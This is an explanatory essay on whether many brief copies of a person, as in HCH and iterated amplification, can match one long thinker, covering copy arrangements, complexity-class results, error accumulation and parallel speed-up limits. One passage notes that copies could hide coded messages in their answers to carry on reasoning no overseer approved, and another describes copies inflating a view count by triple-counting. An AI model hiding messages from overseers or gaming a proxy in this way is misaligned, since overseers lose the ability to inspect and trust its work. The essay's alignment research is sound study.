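# Can many people thinking briefly replace one person thinking for a long time?

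## What is the difference between one long thinker and many brief ones?

Several proposals in AI alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems act as their operators intend, define what a person would conclude "given enough time" by imagining many copies of that person. Each copy thinks for some minutes or days and passes written questions and answers to the others. The proposals depend on the claim that the copies together could reach what the person alone would reach by thinking for years. In this report, the long thinker is the person who works on a question for months or years, with memory intact. A brief thinker is a copy of the same person who starts fresh, thinks for a fixed short time and leaves only a written answer behind. Nobody can copy people, so the group of copies serves as a definition of an ideal answer, and as something that AI systems might approximate by imitating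 the copies. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano wrote the best-known of these proposals.

For some tasks, it is easy to believe that many people thinking briefly could replace one person thinking for a long time. Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, gave the example of deciding where to buy a house. She would consider hundreds of cities, each with dozens of neighbourhoods, and judge each neighbourhood on dozens of features, such as safety, walkability and price per square foot. She could go through them all herself if she had a great deal of time, or she could have an army of clones each examine one feature of one neighbourhood. For each neighbourhood, another clone would combine these reports into an overall judgment, and further clones would then compare neighbourhoods in pairs, as in a knockout tournament.

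Suppose there are 200 cities with 30 neighbourhoods each, every neighbourhood is judged on 20 features, and each judgment takes an hour. Judging the features would take 120,000 hours, the overall judgments 6,000, and the tournament 5,999, since each match eliminates one neighbourhood. One person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 66 years. The clones would need 15 hours: one for the features, one for the overall judgments and 13 for the rounds of the tournament.

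The example works because a clone can judge the walkability of one neighbourhood without knowing the crime rate in another, and because the result fits in a short report. It also assumes that the house-hunter already knows what she wants. Someone who spent 66 years looking at houses would probably revise her list of features along the way, but a clone with one hour to judge one feature has little chance to do so.

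We can distinguish three quantities. Total work is the combined thinking time of all the copies, here about 132,000 hours. Serial depth is the time taken by the longest chain of steps in which each step needs the result of the one before, here 15 hours. Unbroken thinking time is how long a single copy thinks before it loses its memory, here one hour.

The lone house-hunter does the same total work as the copies, and her task has the same serial depth of 15 hours, but she has to do the independent steps one at a time. Copies save time when total work exceeds serial depth and there is enough parallel breadth, meaning enough copies that can think at the same time without waiting for each other. In a long calculation where every line uses the line above, total work equals serial depth, so extra copies save no time. They can still take turns, and a line of brief thinkers can match a long thinker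 in both total work and serial depth. It cannot match her unbroken thinking time, because each thinker in it is brief. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether anything valuable happens in one mind over years that written notes would fail to carry over to the next.

### Four ways to arrange the copies

An assembly's serial depth depends on who can read whose work. Ought, a research organisation that studied how to split up cognitive work, describes most of the options in *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*. The taxonomy's basic unit is a human worker, H, who has 15 minutes for a short task.

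In a flat crowd, every copy receives a question at the same time, works on it without seeing the others' work and hands in an answer. A fixed rule, such as a vote, then combines the answers. Ought starts with a single copy, which can solve only the problems that H can solve in 15 minutes. More copies can make more attempts and explore more possibilities, but no line of reasoning runs longer than 15 minutes.

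A relay puts the brief thinkers one after another, each starting from the notes left by the last. Ought writes a relay of three as

f(x, 3) = H(x, 0, H(x, 1, H(x, 2, "init")))

which is easiest to read from the inside out. The first worker sees the task x, the number of workers still to come (2) and an empty starting note. The second sees x, the number 1 and whatever the first worker wrote. The third sees that nobody comes after, and answers. A relay of n workers has n × 15 minutes of serial depth and no parallel breadth at all. Its weak point is the handover cost: the time a new worker spends absorbing the notes, plus whatever the notes failed to record. Ought's condition is that workers can write and read the notes within the available time, and as the notes grow the reading takes a larger share of each 15 minutes.

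In a tree, a worker can put questions to other workers, who can do the same. To find 351 × 5,019, the worker at the top might ask for 300 × 5,019, 50 × 5,019 and 1 × 5,019, and add the three answers to get 1,761,669. Each worker below sees only the question she was given. To keep the tree finite, the asker has a budget of calls, gives part of it to each sub-question and gets back any calls left unused.

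If the asker's 15 minutes keep running while others in the tree work on her questions, the whole tree must finish within 15 minutes, which defeats its purpose. Ought considers pausing her clock, but objects that a real human would keep thinking during the pause. It prefers to have one worker handle everything up to the first question, another continue from there to the second, and so on, with notes passed between them. This enforces the time limit, but it also divides the asker's work among several workers, each of whom thinks without interruption only until the next question.

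Workers in a tree may also need to use material too large for any of them to read. Ought handles this with pointers, which are labels that stand for data. A worker can pass a pointer along without opening it, or open it and look at part of the data, so someone with time for only a few pages can still take a question about a whole book.

Finally, a tree can have shared memory. In a plain tree, information travels only up and down the branches, and a worker's job ends once she has answered. Ought describes several ways to relax these limits. A worker can send follow-up messages to someone she has already consulted, and can give others a pointer to that person. Workspaces can also persist after an answer has gone out, so that a later worker can open one and either make a small improvement or pass. When an answer changes, the system marks every workspace that relied on the old one as stale so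 that somebody revisits it. The group then has something like a memory that lasts after individual workers have finished, although each worker still sees only her own part.

### Considered judgment and HCH

Christiano's definition of considered judgment replaces the long time with access to answers. A person receives a question Q, stored as a computer file of at most one gigabyte, and has a few days to work on it with all the ordinary tools: reasoning, programming, experiments, conversation. She can also call a function J, which takes any question and returns an answer immediately. Write R[Q, J] for the answer she files at the end, and R[J] for the function that gives her answer to every Q in this way. Since she can call J as often as she likes, R[J] should in some sense be at least as good as J. If R[J] differs from J, then J was not her last word. Her considered judgment is a function J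 for which

J = R[J]

so that consulting J and reflecting for another few days leaves every answer where it was.

Such a J always exists if J may answer at random. Suppose the person always gives the opposite of what J tells her about a yes-or-no question. She will reverse any fixed answer, but if J says "yes" half the time, she will also say "yes" half the time. The general case follows from Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, by which continuous maps of certain sets into themselves leave some point unchanged.

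Chess shows how the definition can produce answers far beyond what the person could work out in a few days. Asked whether White wins from some position, she lists White's legal moves and asks J, for each one, whether White wins from the resulting position with Black to play. If the answer is yes for any of them, White wins. J's answers must equal the answers she would give to those questions, which she would work out by listing Black's moves, and so on until checkmate, which she can recognize by looking. If she is right about the final positions and about how to combine answers, then by induction she is right about the first position too. (She has to handle repeated positions with care, or the questions become circular.) Few questions divide into smaller ones as neatly as those about chess. Christiano conceded this, but thought that being able to examine every intermediate question would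 help a lot even with messy ones, such as how best to get to the moon.

Christiano gave the idea its usual form in *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), first posted in January 2016. A man called Hugh has a machine that answers any question by perfectly imitating how Hugh would answer it if he had the machine. So Hugh can consult a copy of Hugh, who can consult another copy, without end. HCH stands for "Humans Consulting HCH". Christiano called it the best way he knew to specify "a human's enlightened judgment" precisely, and in another version he added that it was "a pretty problematic model" with few competitors. Philosophers and other alignment researchers have rival definitions of an idealised self.

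The commenter Richard Kennaway asked where the recursion stops. If Hugh answers a question by asking the machine, the imitated Hugh will do the same, and nobody will ever do any work. Another commenter, Vaniver, agreed that this strategy fails and described one that works, in which Hugh answers whatever he can directly and splits up whatever is too complicated. Faced with a mathematical conjecture, he might see that three lemmas would settle it and ask for a proof of each. The copy who receives the first lemma may split it again, and so on until some copy receives a piece he can prove directly. Each copy then returns his proof to the one who asked for it. Vaniver also noted that the branches may prove the same lemma thousands of times because they don't communicate with each other.

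Another commenter, cousin_it, worried that the definition allows strange solutions, such as a "universal answer" that might brainwash any Hugh who reads it into returning the same answer. If every Hugh returned it, the system would be consistent but useless. Christiano replied that the definition has more than one solution when the chain of questions never ends, and that someone has to rule out the bad ones. The chess player's circular questions are a mild case of the same problem.

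HCH in this form is the plain tree with no limit on its size. Strong HCH is the tree with shared memory. Alex Zhu explains in *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (2018) that its copies can also communicate directly and can read and write to a common external store. Zhu notes that most people mean the plain tree when they write "HCH", while Christiano by then used the name for the strong version. Below, "HCH" alone means the plain tree. The difference matters most for work that needs accumulated knowledge. Zhu asks how the HCH of someone who knows no calculus could design a rocket. He thinks this would be hard for the plain tree but might be possible for strong HCH, which could keep the knowledge in the common store while the humans worked on it rather like ants in a colony. He is unsure how the details would work.

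Neither version can exist, so Christiano defined others that somebody could build. For a prediction algorithm P, HCHᴾ is P's prediction of what a human would say after consulting HCHᴾ. P could instead predict the output of HCH, the infinite ideal, directly. HCHᴾ will generally predict worse than that, but it is easier to implement. In max-HCHᴬ, a reinforcement learning algorithm A (one that learns by trial and reward) looks for the output that a human will rate highest after consulting max-HCHᴬ. A third variant uses the prices of a prediction market. None of these can be more capable than the predictor, learner or market inside it. Christiano did not know whether they would be as capable as what was inside them, but his intuition was that max-HCHᴬ probably could be and the other two probably could not.

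### Ten levels, ten questions, one day each

The definition of HCH leaves open how long each copy thinks. Rafael Harth, commenting on Christiano's post, described HCH as a family of schemes with two settings, the human and the time t that each copy has. He also stated explicitly that when a copy asks a question, time stops for that copy until the answer arrives.

The commenter cousin_it proposed a finite version small enough to calculate. It has ten levels of people, and each person thinks for one day and can put ten questions to the level below. The top level has one person, the next has ten, and so on down to a billion at the lowest. That makes 1,111,111,111 people, who together do about three million years of thinking.

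The length of the longest chain depends on whether the ten questions depend on each other's answers. If everyone asks all ten at once, the top person thinks for part of her day, sends out her questions, and spends the rest of the day on the answers. The people below do the same. Any path from the top to the bottom and back up passes through ten people, each of whom contributes one day, so the longest chain is 10 days. If everyone instead asks one question at a time and needs each answer to frame the next question, no two people ever think at the same moment, and the longest chain includes all 1.1 billion days.

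There is plenty of room between these extremes. If each person asks in k rounds, the longest chain for a tree of L levels is one day plus k times the chain for a tree of L − 1 levels:

T(L) = 1 + k × T(L − 1), with T(1) = 1

| How each person asks the ten questions | Longest chain with ten levels |
|---|---|
| All ten at once | 10 days |
| Five, then five more | 1,023 days (2.8 years) |
| Two at a time, in five rounds | 2,441,406 days (about 6,700 years) |
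| One at a time | 1,111,111,111 days (about 3 million years) |

HCH can therefore work in sequence as well as in parallel. The same people doing the same total work can form a broad, shallow survey, like the house hunt, or a single line of thought longer than the history of the human species. The figures are upper limits, and the quality of a chain depends on the messages passed along it. In every row, no copy thinks for more than one day. Christiano guessed that a tree of this size, with pointers added, might get from no calculus to general relativity, though he said most people were less optimistic.

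### Why give each copy so little time?

The proposals are meant to achieve what long thinking would, yet they forbid it, mainly because examples of it take so much human time to produce. A machine that imitates Hugh has to learn from records of people answering questions, and it may need a great many. One example of a person thinking for a thousand days takes as much human time as 144,000 examples of ten-minute thinking. The short period only has to be long enough for the worker to read the background, do some real work, and write it up.

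The second reason is that other people can read the messages. Ought's *Factored Cognition* contrasts systems whose overseers judge only the final result with systems whose overseers can check each step of the reasoning. Splitting up the work makes the steps explicit, because brief thinkers have to write down everything that passes from one copy to another, whereas a long thinker may keep her reasons in her head.

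It is less clear whether the time limit is a safety measure in itself. Zhu suggests limiting how long an early AI assistant can reflect on a question, so that its trainers can trust it to be too weak to do anything dangerous. But even if each copy has little time, copies that hid coded messages in their answers could together carry on a long train of thought that no overseer had approved. Inspection works only if the copies answer just the question they are given, and a time limit cannot guarantee that.

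There would be little reason to organise many brief thinkers if a model could easily imitate one long thinker. Suppose a model answers as an average person would after thinking for t minutes, and the operator can choose any t. Setting t to a thousand days looks much simpler than organising a tree of ten-minute thinkers. One view is that this should work, because if the model simulates something like a brain moving forward in small steps, a thousand days is just more steps. The opposite view is that people who have thought about a problem for years reach states of mind that no ten-minute record contains, so a model trained on short records would have to extrapolate to them. Multiplication extends well from small numbers to large ones because the same steps repeat, but nobody has shown that human thought works this way. If it doesn't, the tree may fall short too, since its ten-minute thinkers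 never reach those states.

### What the equivalence rests on

HCH is a definition, and it doesn't guarantee good answers. The answers will be good only if something like the factored cognition hypothesis is true, which says that people can break hard thinking into small questions, each answerable without knowing the whole. Ought refers to "many small and mostly independent tasks", and the word "mostly" matters because hardly any real task splits as cleanly as the house hunt.

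Zhu gives an example of how splitting a task can go wrong. The operator of an assembly wants to increase YouTube's revenue, and one group of copies proposes increasing the number of views to achieve this. Another group, told only to increase views, competently does so by counting every view three times. Each group has done its assigned task, and the error lies in how the tasks were connected. Ought has the same worry about large trees. Every step may look right to the worker who takes it, and since nobody sees the whole, the failure can go unnoticed. Ought proposes letting workers retrieve the record of the entire computation and assign other workers to examine it. It concedes that this may be circular, because examining a huge computation in small pieces is itself the kind of hard task the tree was supposed to make possible.

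On the other side, there is a simple argument that HCH can do whatever a long thinker does. In Zhu's version, one copy makes partial progress on a question, hands it to another copy and asks for more, and so on for as long as necessary. A relay therefore fits inside a tree with enough levels. If HCH can stand in for one person thinking for a long time, Zhu argues, it can also stand in for a team of such people, then for teams of teams, and eventually for a corporation or an economy as large as the United States'. The later steps follow fairly easily from the first. But the first step assumes that a fresh copy can continue from a written account of partial progress as the original would have, and the sceptics doubt this.

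Its supporters have mostly treated the equivalence as a hope. In an online discussion in 2021, the alignment researcher John Wentworth compared the problem of supervising a capable AI system to that of a business owner who knows no law and needs to get a good contract from a lawyer. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, suggested giving the owner a long time to think, since a year studying the relevant law might be enough, and said that iterated amplification offered hope of this. Iterated amplification is Christiano's training scheme for approximating HCH. An AI system learns to imitate a person helped by several copies of the current system, and the improved system then replaces those helpers. Wentworth objected that the scheme adds people without giving any of them more time. Shah agreed that he had spoken loosely and instead described 2¹⁰⁰ copies of the owner drafting the contract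 together. Wentworth asked where the idea had come from that this would give the benefits of one person thinking for a long time, and said he saw no reason at all to expect it.

Cotra answered with the house hunt. Wentworth replied that this assumes that problems factor. She accepted the point and added that, in her case, the question that has to factor is how good an AI system's proposed action is. Christiano confirmed that he had in mind an assembly comparable to one person thinking for a long time, if all went well, but said nobody knew whether it would. He also doubted that "a human thinking for 10,000 years" has a clear meaning. HCH was one attempt to give it one. Shah said the comparison did not need to be literally true. He used it as an intuition pump (a picture that makes a conclusion easier to believe) for the claim that a large team of copies of a non-expert could be as capable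 as an expert.

Wentworth found that weaker claim more sensible. He thinks HCH resembles an endless bureaucracy, in which everyone has underlings and nobody thinks for long, and that calling it equivalent to a long thinker wrongly implies that the two have a similar structure. He is right that their structures differ, but processes with different structures can still reach the same answers. For example, several clerks taking turns at a long division can get the same result as one clerk working alone, if they can read each other's handwriting.

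## Can brief thinkers carry out a long chain of reasoning?

In *On Computable Numbers* (1936), Alan Turing answered this question for calculations done by following rules with pencil and paper. In one version of his argument, a person does one step at a sitting, leaves, forgets the work, and comes back later to do the next step. He can do this if he leaves a note with instructions for doing one step and writing the next note. The note replaces his state of mind. Together with the symbols already on the paper, it determines how the calculation continues, so anyone who can follow the note can take his place. A relay of people, each doing one step, can therefore finish any calculation that one person thinking for a long time can finish by following rules.

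### Passing on the whole state

Christiano used the same idea to argue that considered judgment could reach the results of very long computations. Suppose somebody asks a person for the result of a computation C that needs at most a gigabyte of memory. She advances C by one step to get C′, then asks her oracle J, "What is the result of computation C′?" A copy of her gets this question, takes another step, and asks about C″. The copy who receives a finished computation reads off the result, and the others pass it back unchanged.

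In Euclid's method for finding the largest number that divides two others, each copy has to do only one division and doesn't need to know how many came before. The method divides the larger number by the smaller, then repeats with the smaller number and the remainder until the remainder is zero. Given 1,071 and 462, the first copy finds a remainder of 147 and asks the next copy about 462 and 147. The second finds a remainder of 21 and asks the third about 147 and 21. The third finds that 21 divides 147 exactly and answers 21, which is also the answer to the original question.

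The one-gigabyte file limits how much each copy can pass to the next, but it hardly limits the length of the chain. A gigabyte is eight billion bits, so the file can be in 2 to the power of eight billion different states, and a computation that halts can pass through any number of them without repeating one. The chain saves no time, but nobody in it has to think for longer than one step.

### When the state is too large for any message

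Some computations need far more memory than one copy could read or write. The copies can still carry them out if each asks about only a small part of the memory at a time.

The standard model of a computer here is the Turing machine, which has a row of cells with a symbol in each, a head that stands at one cell, and a small internal state. At each step the machine reads the symbol under the head, may replace it, and moves the head by at most one cell. If we count the head and the internal state as part of the content of the cell where the head stands, then a cell's content after step t depends only on the contents of that cell and its two neighbours after step t − 1. A copy can therefore work out what is in cell i after step t by asking what was in cells i − 1, i and i + 1 after step t − 1.

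Take a machine that adds one to a binary number. The head starts at the rightmost digit. If it finds a 1, it writes 0 and moves left, which carries the one. If it finds a 0, it writes 1 and the machine halts. Here it turns 011, which is three, into 100, which is four. The star marks the position of the head:

| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1 | 1* |
| After step 1 | 0 | 1* | 0 |
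| After step 2 | 0* | 0 | 0 |
| After step 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a copy has to say what cell 1 contains after step 3. She asks about cells 0, 1 and 2 after step 2, and hears "blank", "0 with the head" and "0". By the rule, the machine replaces the 0 under the head with a 1, so she answers "1".

The copy who told her about cell 1 had asked about cells 0, 1 and 2 after step 1. He heard "blank", "0" and "1 with the head", and worked out that the head would move left into cell 1. The copy who told him about cell 2 had asked about cells 1, 2 and 3 at the start. Copies asked about the start read the answer from the original problem. (In this example the left-hand neighbour never matters, because the head only moves left. In general it can move either way.)

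Each copy handles three symbols and a rule, however long the row is, but the number of calls grows exponentially with the number of steps. In a three-step run, the first question leads to three, those lead to nine, and those lead to 27 about the starting row. A run of t steps ends in 3ᵗ questions, which is about 5 × 10⁴⁷ for 100 steps.

Nearly all of these questions are repeats. In the three-step example, the copies deal with 40 questions, counting the first, but only 16 different ones. For t steps, there are at most (t + 1)² different questions, which is 10,201 for 100 steps. If every copy writes her answer in a shared store and looks there before asking, the copies can reuse each other's answers. The plain tree has no such store, so its copies have to work out the same cells again and again. Strong HCH has no built-in table of answers either, but its copies could agree to keep one in their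 shared external store.

### What complexity theory says about the tree

Complexity theory sorts problems by how the time or memory needed to solve them grows with n, the length of the question. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems a machine can solve in polynomial time, meaning a number of steps bounded by something like n² or n³. PSPACE contains those it can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. EXP contains those it can solve in exponential time, such as 2ⁿ steps. Everything in P is in PSPACE, and everything in PSPACE is in EXP. EXP is known to be larger than P, but nobody has proved that PSPACE differs from either of them.

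The mathematics of the tree is older than HCH. Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer, in *Alternation* (1981), studied a machine that can split into several processes. Each process runs on its own, reports "accept" or "reject" to its parent and then ends. At some splits the parent accepts if any of its offspring accept, and at others only if all of them do. In chess, for example, White is winning if some move leaves Black with only losing replies. The machine's running time is the length of its longest branch, which corresponds to the depth of the tree of copies. Its memory is the most that any single process uses, which corresponds to how much one copy can hold.

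If the depth is polynomial in n, these machines solve exactly the problems in PSPACE. To check whether a computation gets from one state to another, a process guesses the state halfway between them, and further processes check the two halves in the same way. Passing the state along one step at a time would require too much depth, because a computation in PSPACE may take exponentially many steps. The depth stays small because the guessing uses an enormous number of processes.

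Conversely, one ordinary machine can work through the whole tree branch by branch, storing only the current process and its place in the tree. So one person with a small notebook and enough time could solve any problem that such a tree can solve.

If the depth has no limit but each process still has only polynomial memory, the machines solve exactly the problems in EXP. Chandra and colleagues proved one half of this with the cell-by-cell construction. Their version uses four earlier symbols instead of three because it writes the machine's internal state as a separate symbol in the row. Since a process can only return "accept" or "reject", it can't tell its parent which symbol a cell contains. The parent instead guesses all four symbols, and its offspring check them.

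For the other half, an ordinary machine lists every state a process could be in. Each state is short, so there are only exponentially many. The machine marks them all as undecided, then goes through the list repeatedly, filling in whatever follows from the entries already decided, until a pass changes nothing. The list does the same job as the shared store of answers. Questions that lead back to themselves stay undecided, whereas Christiano's definition can allow several consistent answers to them.

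Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, applied this kind of analysis to HCH in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020). He treated the human as a polynomial-time algorithm that can consult the model that imitates her. A proposal "accesses" a class if, for every problem in the class, the human has a strategy that makes any perfectly trained model answer correctly. Imitating an unaided human accesses P. Hubinger proved that the plain tree accesses PSPACE, using essentially Christiano's argument. The question contains the whole tape of a Turing machine, which must be short enough for the human to copy. She advances the machine by one step and asks again. This chain of questions may be exponentially deep, unlike the construction in *Alternation*.

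Later in July 2020 he raised the result to EXP in *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, with help from Sam Eisenstat ("weak HCH" is his name for the plain tree). Each question is now about one step and one position on the tape. The step and position numbers can be exponentially large, but they are still short to write: step 10¹⁰⁰ takes only 101 digits. The first copy works out a number of steps by which the machine must have stopped, and asks what state the machine is in at that step. As written, one rule gives the old symbol for a cell that the machine has just overwritten, but this is easy to fix because the copy has all the information needed to work out the new symbol.

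Hubinger's first post gives a stronger result for strong HCH, where copies can use pointers, which are labels that let them refer to data without reading it. The machine's tape is stored as a chain of linked pieces, and each copy changes only the piece under the head. Strong HCH can then solve any problem that some machine is guaranteed to solve eventually, however much time and memory that machine needs.

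Debate, a scheme in which two AI models argue in front of a human judge, can decide a similar class of problems to the shallow tree. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) report that the class of problems debate can efficiently decide is PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE plus a short hint that depends only on the length of the question.

Hubinger's results are about perfectly trained models, and nobody could build a tree with 5 × 10⁴⁷ copies. Treating a person as a polynomial-time algorithm is also artificial, because complexity classes describe how the time or memory needed grows with the size of a problem, while a person has fixed limits. No one could multiply a trillion numbers by hand, although the problem is in P, and people can solve small examples of problems that most experts believe lie outside P. Still, the results show that a limit on each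 copy's time and messages needn't limit the whole tree in the same way, so those limits alone don't show that HCH falls short of a long thinker.

### What the copies need to be given

In all these proofs, somebody has already supplied the procedure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* defines an effective method as a finite number of exact instructions that produce the desired result in a finite number of steps "if carried out without error". Euclid's method is an example. A mathematician who wonders whether a conjecture is true usually has no such instructions, and may spend much of her working life finding out what to try.

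In principle, the copies could get around this by simulating the long thinker, if her brain follows physical laws that a computer could simulate. Her years of thought would then be a long computation. Given a complete description of her brain and surroundings at the start, the copies could work out her conclusion one small step at a time, though the group might not understand it. But HCH doesn't give the copies such a description. They have only their own memories and the question, and nobody can write down her own brain state by introspection. So we can't infer from this that the copies would reach her conclusion by thinking in the ordinary way.

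Turing assumed that we need to consider only finitely many states of mind, and that a person can avoid the more complicated ones by writing more symbols on the paper. Kurt Gödel objected in a note published in 1972 that the mind is constantly developing, since we understand abstract terms more precisely as we keep using them. He thought that even if the mind has finitely many states at each stage of its development, their number might grow without limit.

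This criticism probably doesn't apply to Turing, because he was analysing calculation by rule and didn't need to claim that all thinking is like that. It is more of a problem for someone who uses his argument to support HCH. If the long thinker's grasp of a concept improves over ten years, then she follows a different rule in the tenth year than in the first. The copies can match her only if their notes convey that improvement.

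The cell-by-cell construction also requires each small part of the state to depend on only a few other parts. Turing machines work this way by design, but an editor's judgment may not. If she reads a 900-page manuscript and decides to cut the second chapter, her decision may depend on any page, so a copy of her can't reproduce it by asking about three neighbouring paragraphs. The simpler method of passing on the whole state still works if the manuscript fits in one message and a copy has time to read it. Otherwise, someone has to find a way to divide the judgment into small ones, and the proof doesn't provide one.

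### How errors accumulate

The proofs also assume that nobody makes mistakes. Suppose that each copy in a relay does her step correctly 99.9% of the time, that mistakes are independent of each other, and that any mistake spoils the result. The chance that 1,000 steps all go right is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

or about 37%. For 10,000 steps it is about one in 22,000. To have a 99% chance of getting through 1,000 steps, the copies would have to be right about 99.999% of the time. A long thinker with the same error rate would do no better unless she checked her work.

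One remedy is to give each step to several copies and take the majority answer. With three copies, the majority is wrong only if at least two copies are wrong, which happens about three times in a million. With five copies, the majority is wrong about once in a hundred million times.

| Copies voting on each step | All correct over 1,000 steps | Over 10,000 steps | Over 1,000,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
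| One | 37% | 0.005% | practically never |
| Three | 99.7% | 97% | 5% |
| Five | 99.999% | 99.99% | 99% |

A little voting can therefore prevent many errors, and researchers have since tried it with language models on a task of more than a million steps. But a copy still has to count the votes, and if that copy makes a mistake once in 10,000 steps, adding more voters can't bring the error rate below that. Christiano compared the problem to computing with unreliable parts, where success depends on whether the correcting step removes more errors than it adds. His intuition was that careful people could meet this condition.

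The cell-by-cell tree is more fragile than the relay because it requires many more questions. A run of six steps takes 1,093, and at 99.9% reliability the chance that every copy answers correctly is about 33%. Some mistakes would be harmless, so the final answer is right somewhat more often. A shared store reduces the number of questions to 49 and raises the chance that every copy answers correctly to about 95%.

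But if an entry in the store is wrong, everyone who looks it up gets the wrong answer. Without the store, voting works unusually well. Suppose that three copies answer every question, each using information from separate branches of the tree, with a vote at every level. Then the majority answer at the top is wrong only about three times in a million, however deep the tree is, because a mistake in one branch doesn't affect the others. Each copy has to make nine calls instead of three, so the bottom row for three steps has 729 questions instead of 27.

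All of this assumes that the voters make different mistakes, which is doubtful if they are copies of the same person. If Hugh believes that 7 × 8 is 54, so does every copy of Hugh, and a thousand of them will vote for 54.

Suppose the error rate is still one in 1,000 steps, but a tenth of the errors are of this shared kind. Voting can remove nearly all the other errors, but the shared ones still occur at one step in 10,000. Even with unlimited voters, the chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error is therefore about 90%, and the chance of completing 10,000 is about 37%. Voting makes things worse on a question that most copies get wrong. If each copy has a 60% chance of making the same mistake, a majority vote among three makes it about 65% of the time, and a vote among 101 about 98%.

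Having the copies use different methods helps. To work out 7 × 8, one can add eight sevens, another can double 7 × 4, and a third can divide the proposed answer by 8. This catches slips and gaps in memory, but it is less useful against a prejudice or false assumption that Hugh brings to every method he knows.

Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute addresses such errors in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025). The post is about debate, where the underlying computation is typically a tree with human answers at the ends of its branches. It describes a protocol that tolerates a fraction ε of wrong human answers, even if no one knows which ones are wrong. In a comment, Wei Dai asked how to decide what ε should be.

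The fraction's meaning also depends on which questions it covers. Almost all possible questions are meaningless strings of symbols, so a predictor could be right about 99.999% of them and wrong about every question a person would ask. Christiano's remedy was to train his predictor on the kinds of questions that come up when people answer other questions. That makes the average error rate more informative, but a single long chain may still contain many questions of the kind Hugh gets wrong.

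## Can more copies shorten a chain whose steps depend on each other?

Giving a step to several copies can make it more reliable, but it doesn't let the next step start any sooner. Programmers who spread a calculation over many processors face the same limit. They write T₁ for the total work and T∞ for the span, their term for the serial depth.

P copies need at least T₁/P hours, because together they can do no more than P hours of work in an hour. They also need at least T∞ hours, because they have to do the steps of the longest chain one after another. If no copy sits idle while a step is ready for her, the time they take, T_P, satisfies

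T_P ≤ T₁/P + T∞

Computer scientists usually call this Brent's bound, after a 1974 result by Richard Brent. Lecture slides from MIT (2024) give a short proof. There can be at most T₁/P hours in which every copy is busy, since each such hour uses up P hours of work. In any other hour, some copies have nothing to do because others are already doing every step that is ready. Each of these hours shortens the longest remaining chain by an hour, so there can be at most T∞ of them.

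Suppose a question takes 10,000 hours of work, and 1,000 of those hours form a chain. A hundred copies need at least 1,000 hours and at most 10,000/100 + 1,000 = 1,100. MIT's *Homework 5* includes an exercise to prove a slightly tighter upper bound, (T₁ − T∞)/P + T∞, where T₁ is the total work, T∞ is the length of the chain, and P is the number of copies. This gives 1,090 hours.

| Copies | Hours needed, at least | Hours needed, at most |
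|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1,900 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 1,090 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,009 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | just over 1,000 |

The first ten copies save at least 8,100 hours, and the next 90 save at most 900. Extra copies keep helping the house hunt at much larger numbers, because its longest chain takes only 15 of its roughly 132,000 hours of work. A thousand copies would finish it in at most 147 hours, and enough copies could finish it about 8,800 times as fast as one person.

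A better-known formula, Amdahl's law, goes back to the computer designer Gene Amdahl's *Validity of the Single Processor Approach to Achieving Large Scale Computing Capabilities* (1967). If processors can divide a fraction p of the work perfectly among themselves and have to do the rest one step at a time, N processors speed it up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/N)

which approaches 1/(1 − p) as N grows. In our example p is 0.9, so the factor can never exceed ten. With 100 copies it is 9.17, which again gives 1,090 hours. The two results agree because Amdahl's law assumes that nobody else can do anything useful while the chain is under way, and that is the worst case for the copies.

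Extra copies can often do useful work. While one copy works through a 1,000-hour chain, 99 others can spend 99,000 hours checking her steps or following up alternatives she rejected. This may well improve the conclusion, but it doesn't produce it any sooner.

The span also depends on the method. Someone who adds 1,024 numbers by keeping a running total does 1,023 additions in a row, each of which needs the previous total. A group can add the numbers in pairs, then add the 512 results in pairs, and so on until one number is left. The group still does 1,023 additions, but its longest chain is only ten. *Data Parallel Algorithms* (Hillis and Steele, 1986) describes a series of such methods and reports that they succeed "even on problems that at first glance seem inherently serial". So the fact that one person took many steps in order doesn't prove that copies would need a long chain. Proving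 that would mean ruling out every method with a shorter chain, which is much harder.

### Chains that nobody knows how to shorten

Complexity theorists have a precise version of this question. The class NC contains the problems in P that can be solved in parallel when the number of processors grows polynomially with n, the length of the input, and the time grows no faster than a fixed power of log n. For an input of a million bits, log n is about 20, so even its cube is about 8,000. Sorting a list and multiplying matrices are both in NC.

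Everything in NC is in P, since a single processor can do the work of polynomially many in polynomial time. Nobody knows whether the reverse is true, but most complexity theorists think some problems in P are not in NC.

The main evidence that more copies can't always shorten such a chain comes from P-complete problems. A standard example is to work out the output of a circuit from its inputs and a diagram of its AND, OR and NOT gates. One person can easily go through the gates in order, but a gate may depend on any of the earlier ones, and nobody knows a much faster way that works for every circuit. Many processors working together can quickly translate any problem in P into a question about a circuit. A fast parallel method for circuits would therefore give one for every problem in P, including those that people have so far failed to parallelise. This suggests that no such method exists,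 but doesn't prove it.

Extra processors can always provide some speed-up. Williams proved in *Parallelizing Time With Polynomial Circuits* that polynomially many processors can cut a computation of t steps to about t/log t. For a million steps, that is a factor of about 20, ignoring constant factors. He also proved that, within certain limits, roughly 2^(t/d) processors can cut the time further, to about d steps, so each further halving of the time roughly squares the number of processors needed.

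In *Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto*, Rivest, Shamir and Wagner (1996) wanted to encrypt a message so that no one could read it until a certain time had passed, so they looked for a chain of steps that nobody could shorten. Making people search for a secret key wouldn't work, since N computers can search N times as fast as one. They wanted a problem more like having a baby, which, they noted, two women can't do in 4.5 months.

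In repeated squaring, each step needs the result of the previous one. The solver squares a number a, divides by a fixed number n and keeps the remainder. The solver then does the same to the remainder, and so on, for t rounds in all. If n is 77 and a is 2, the first five results are 4, 16, 25, 9 and 4 again, and the tenth is 16.

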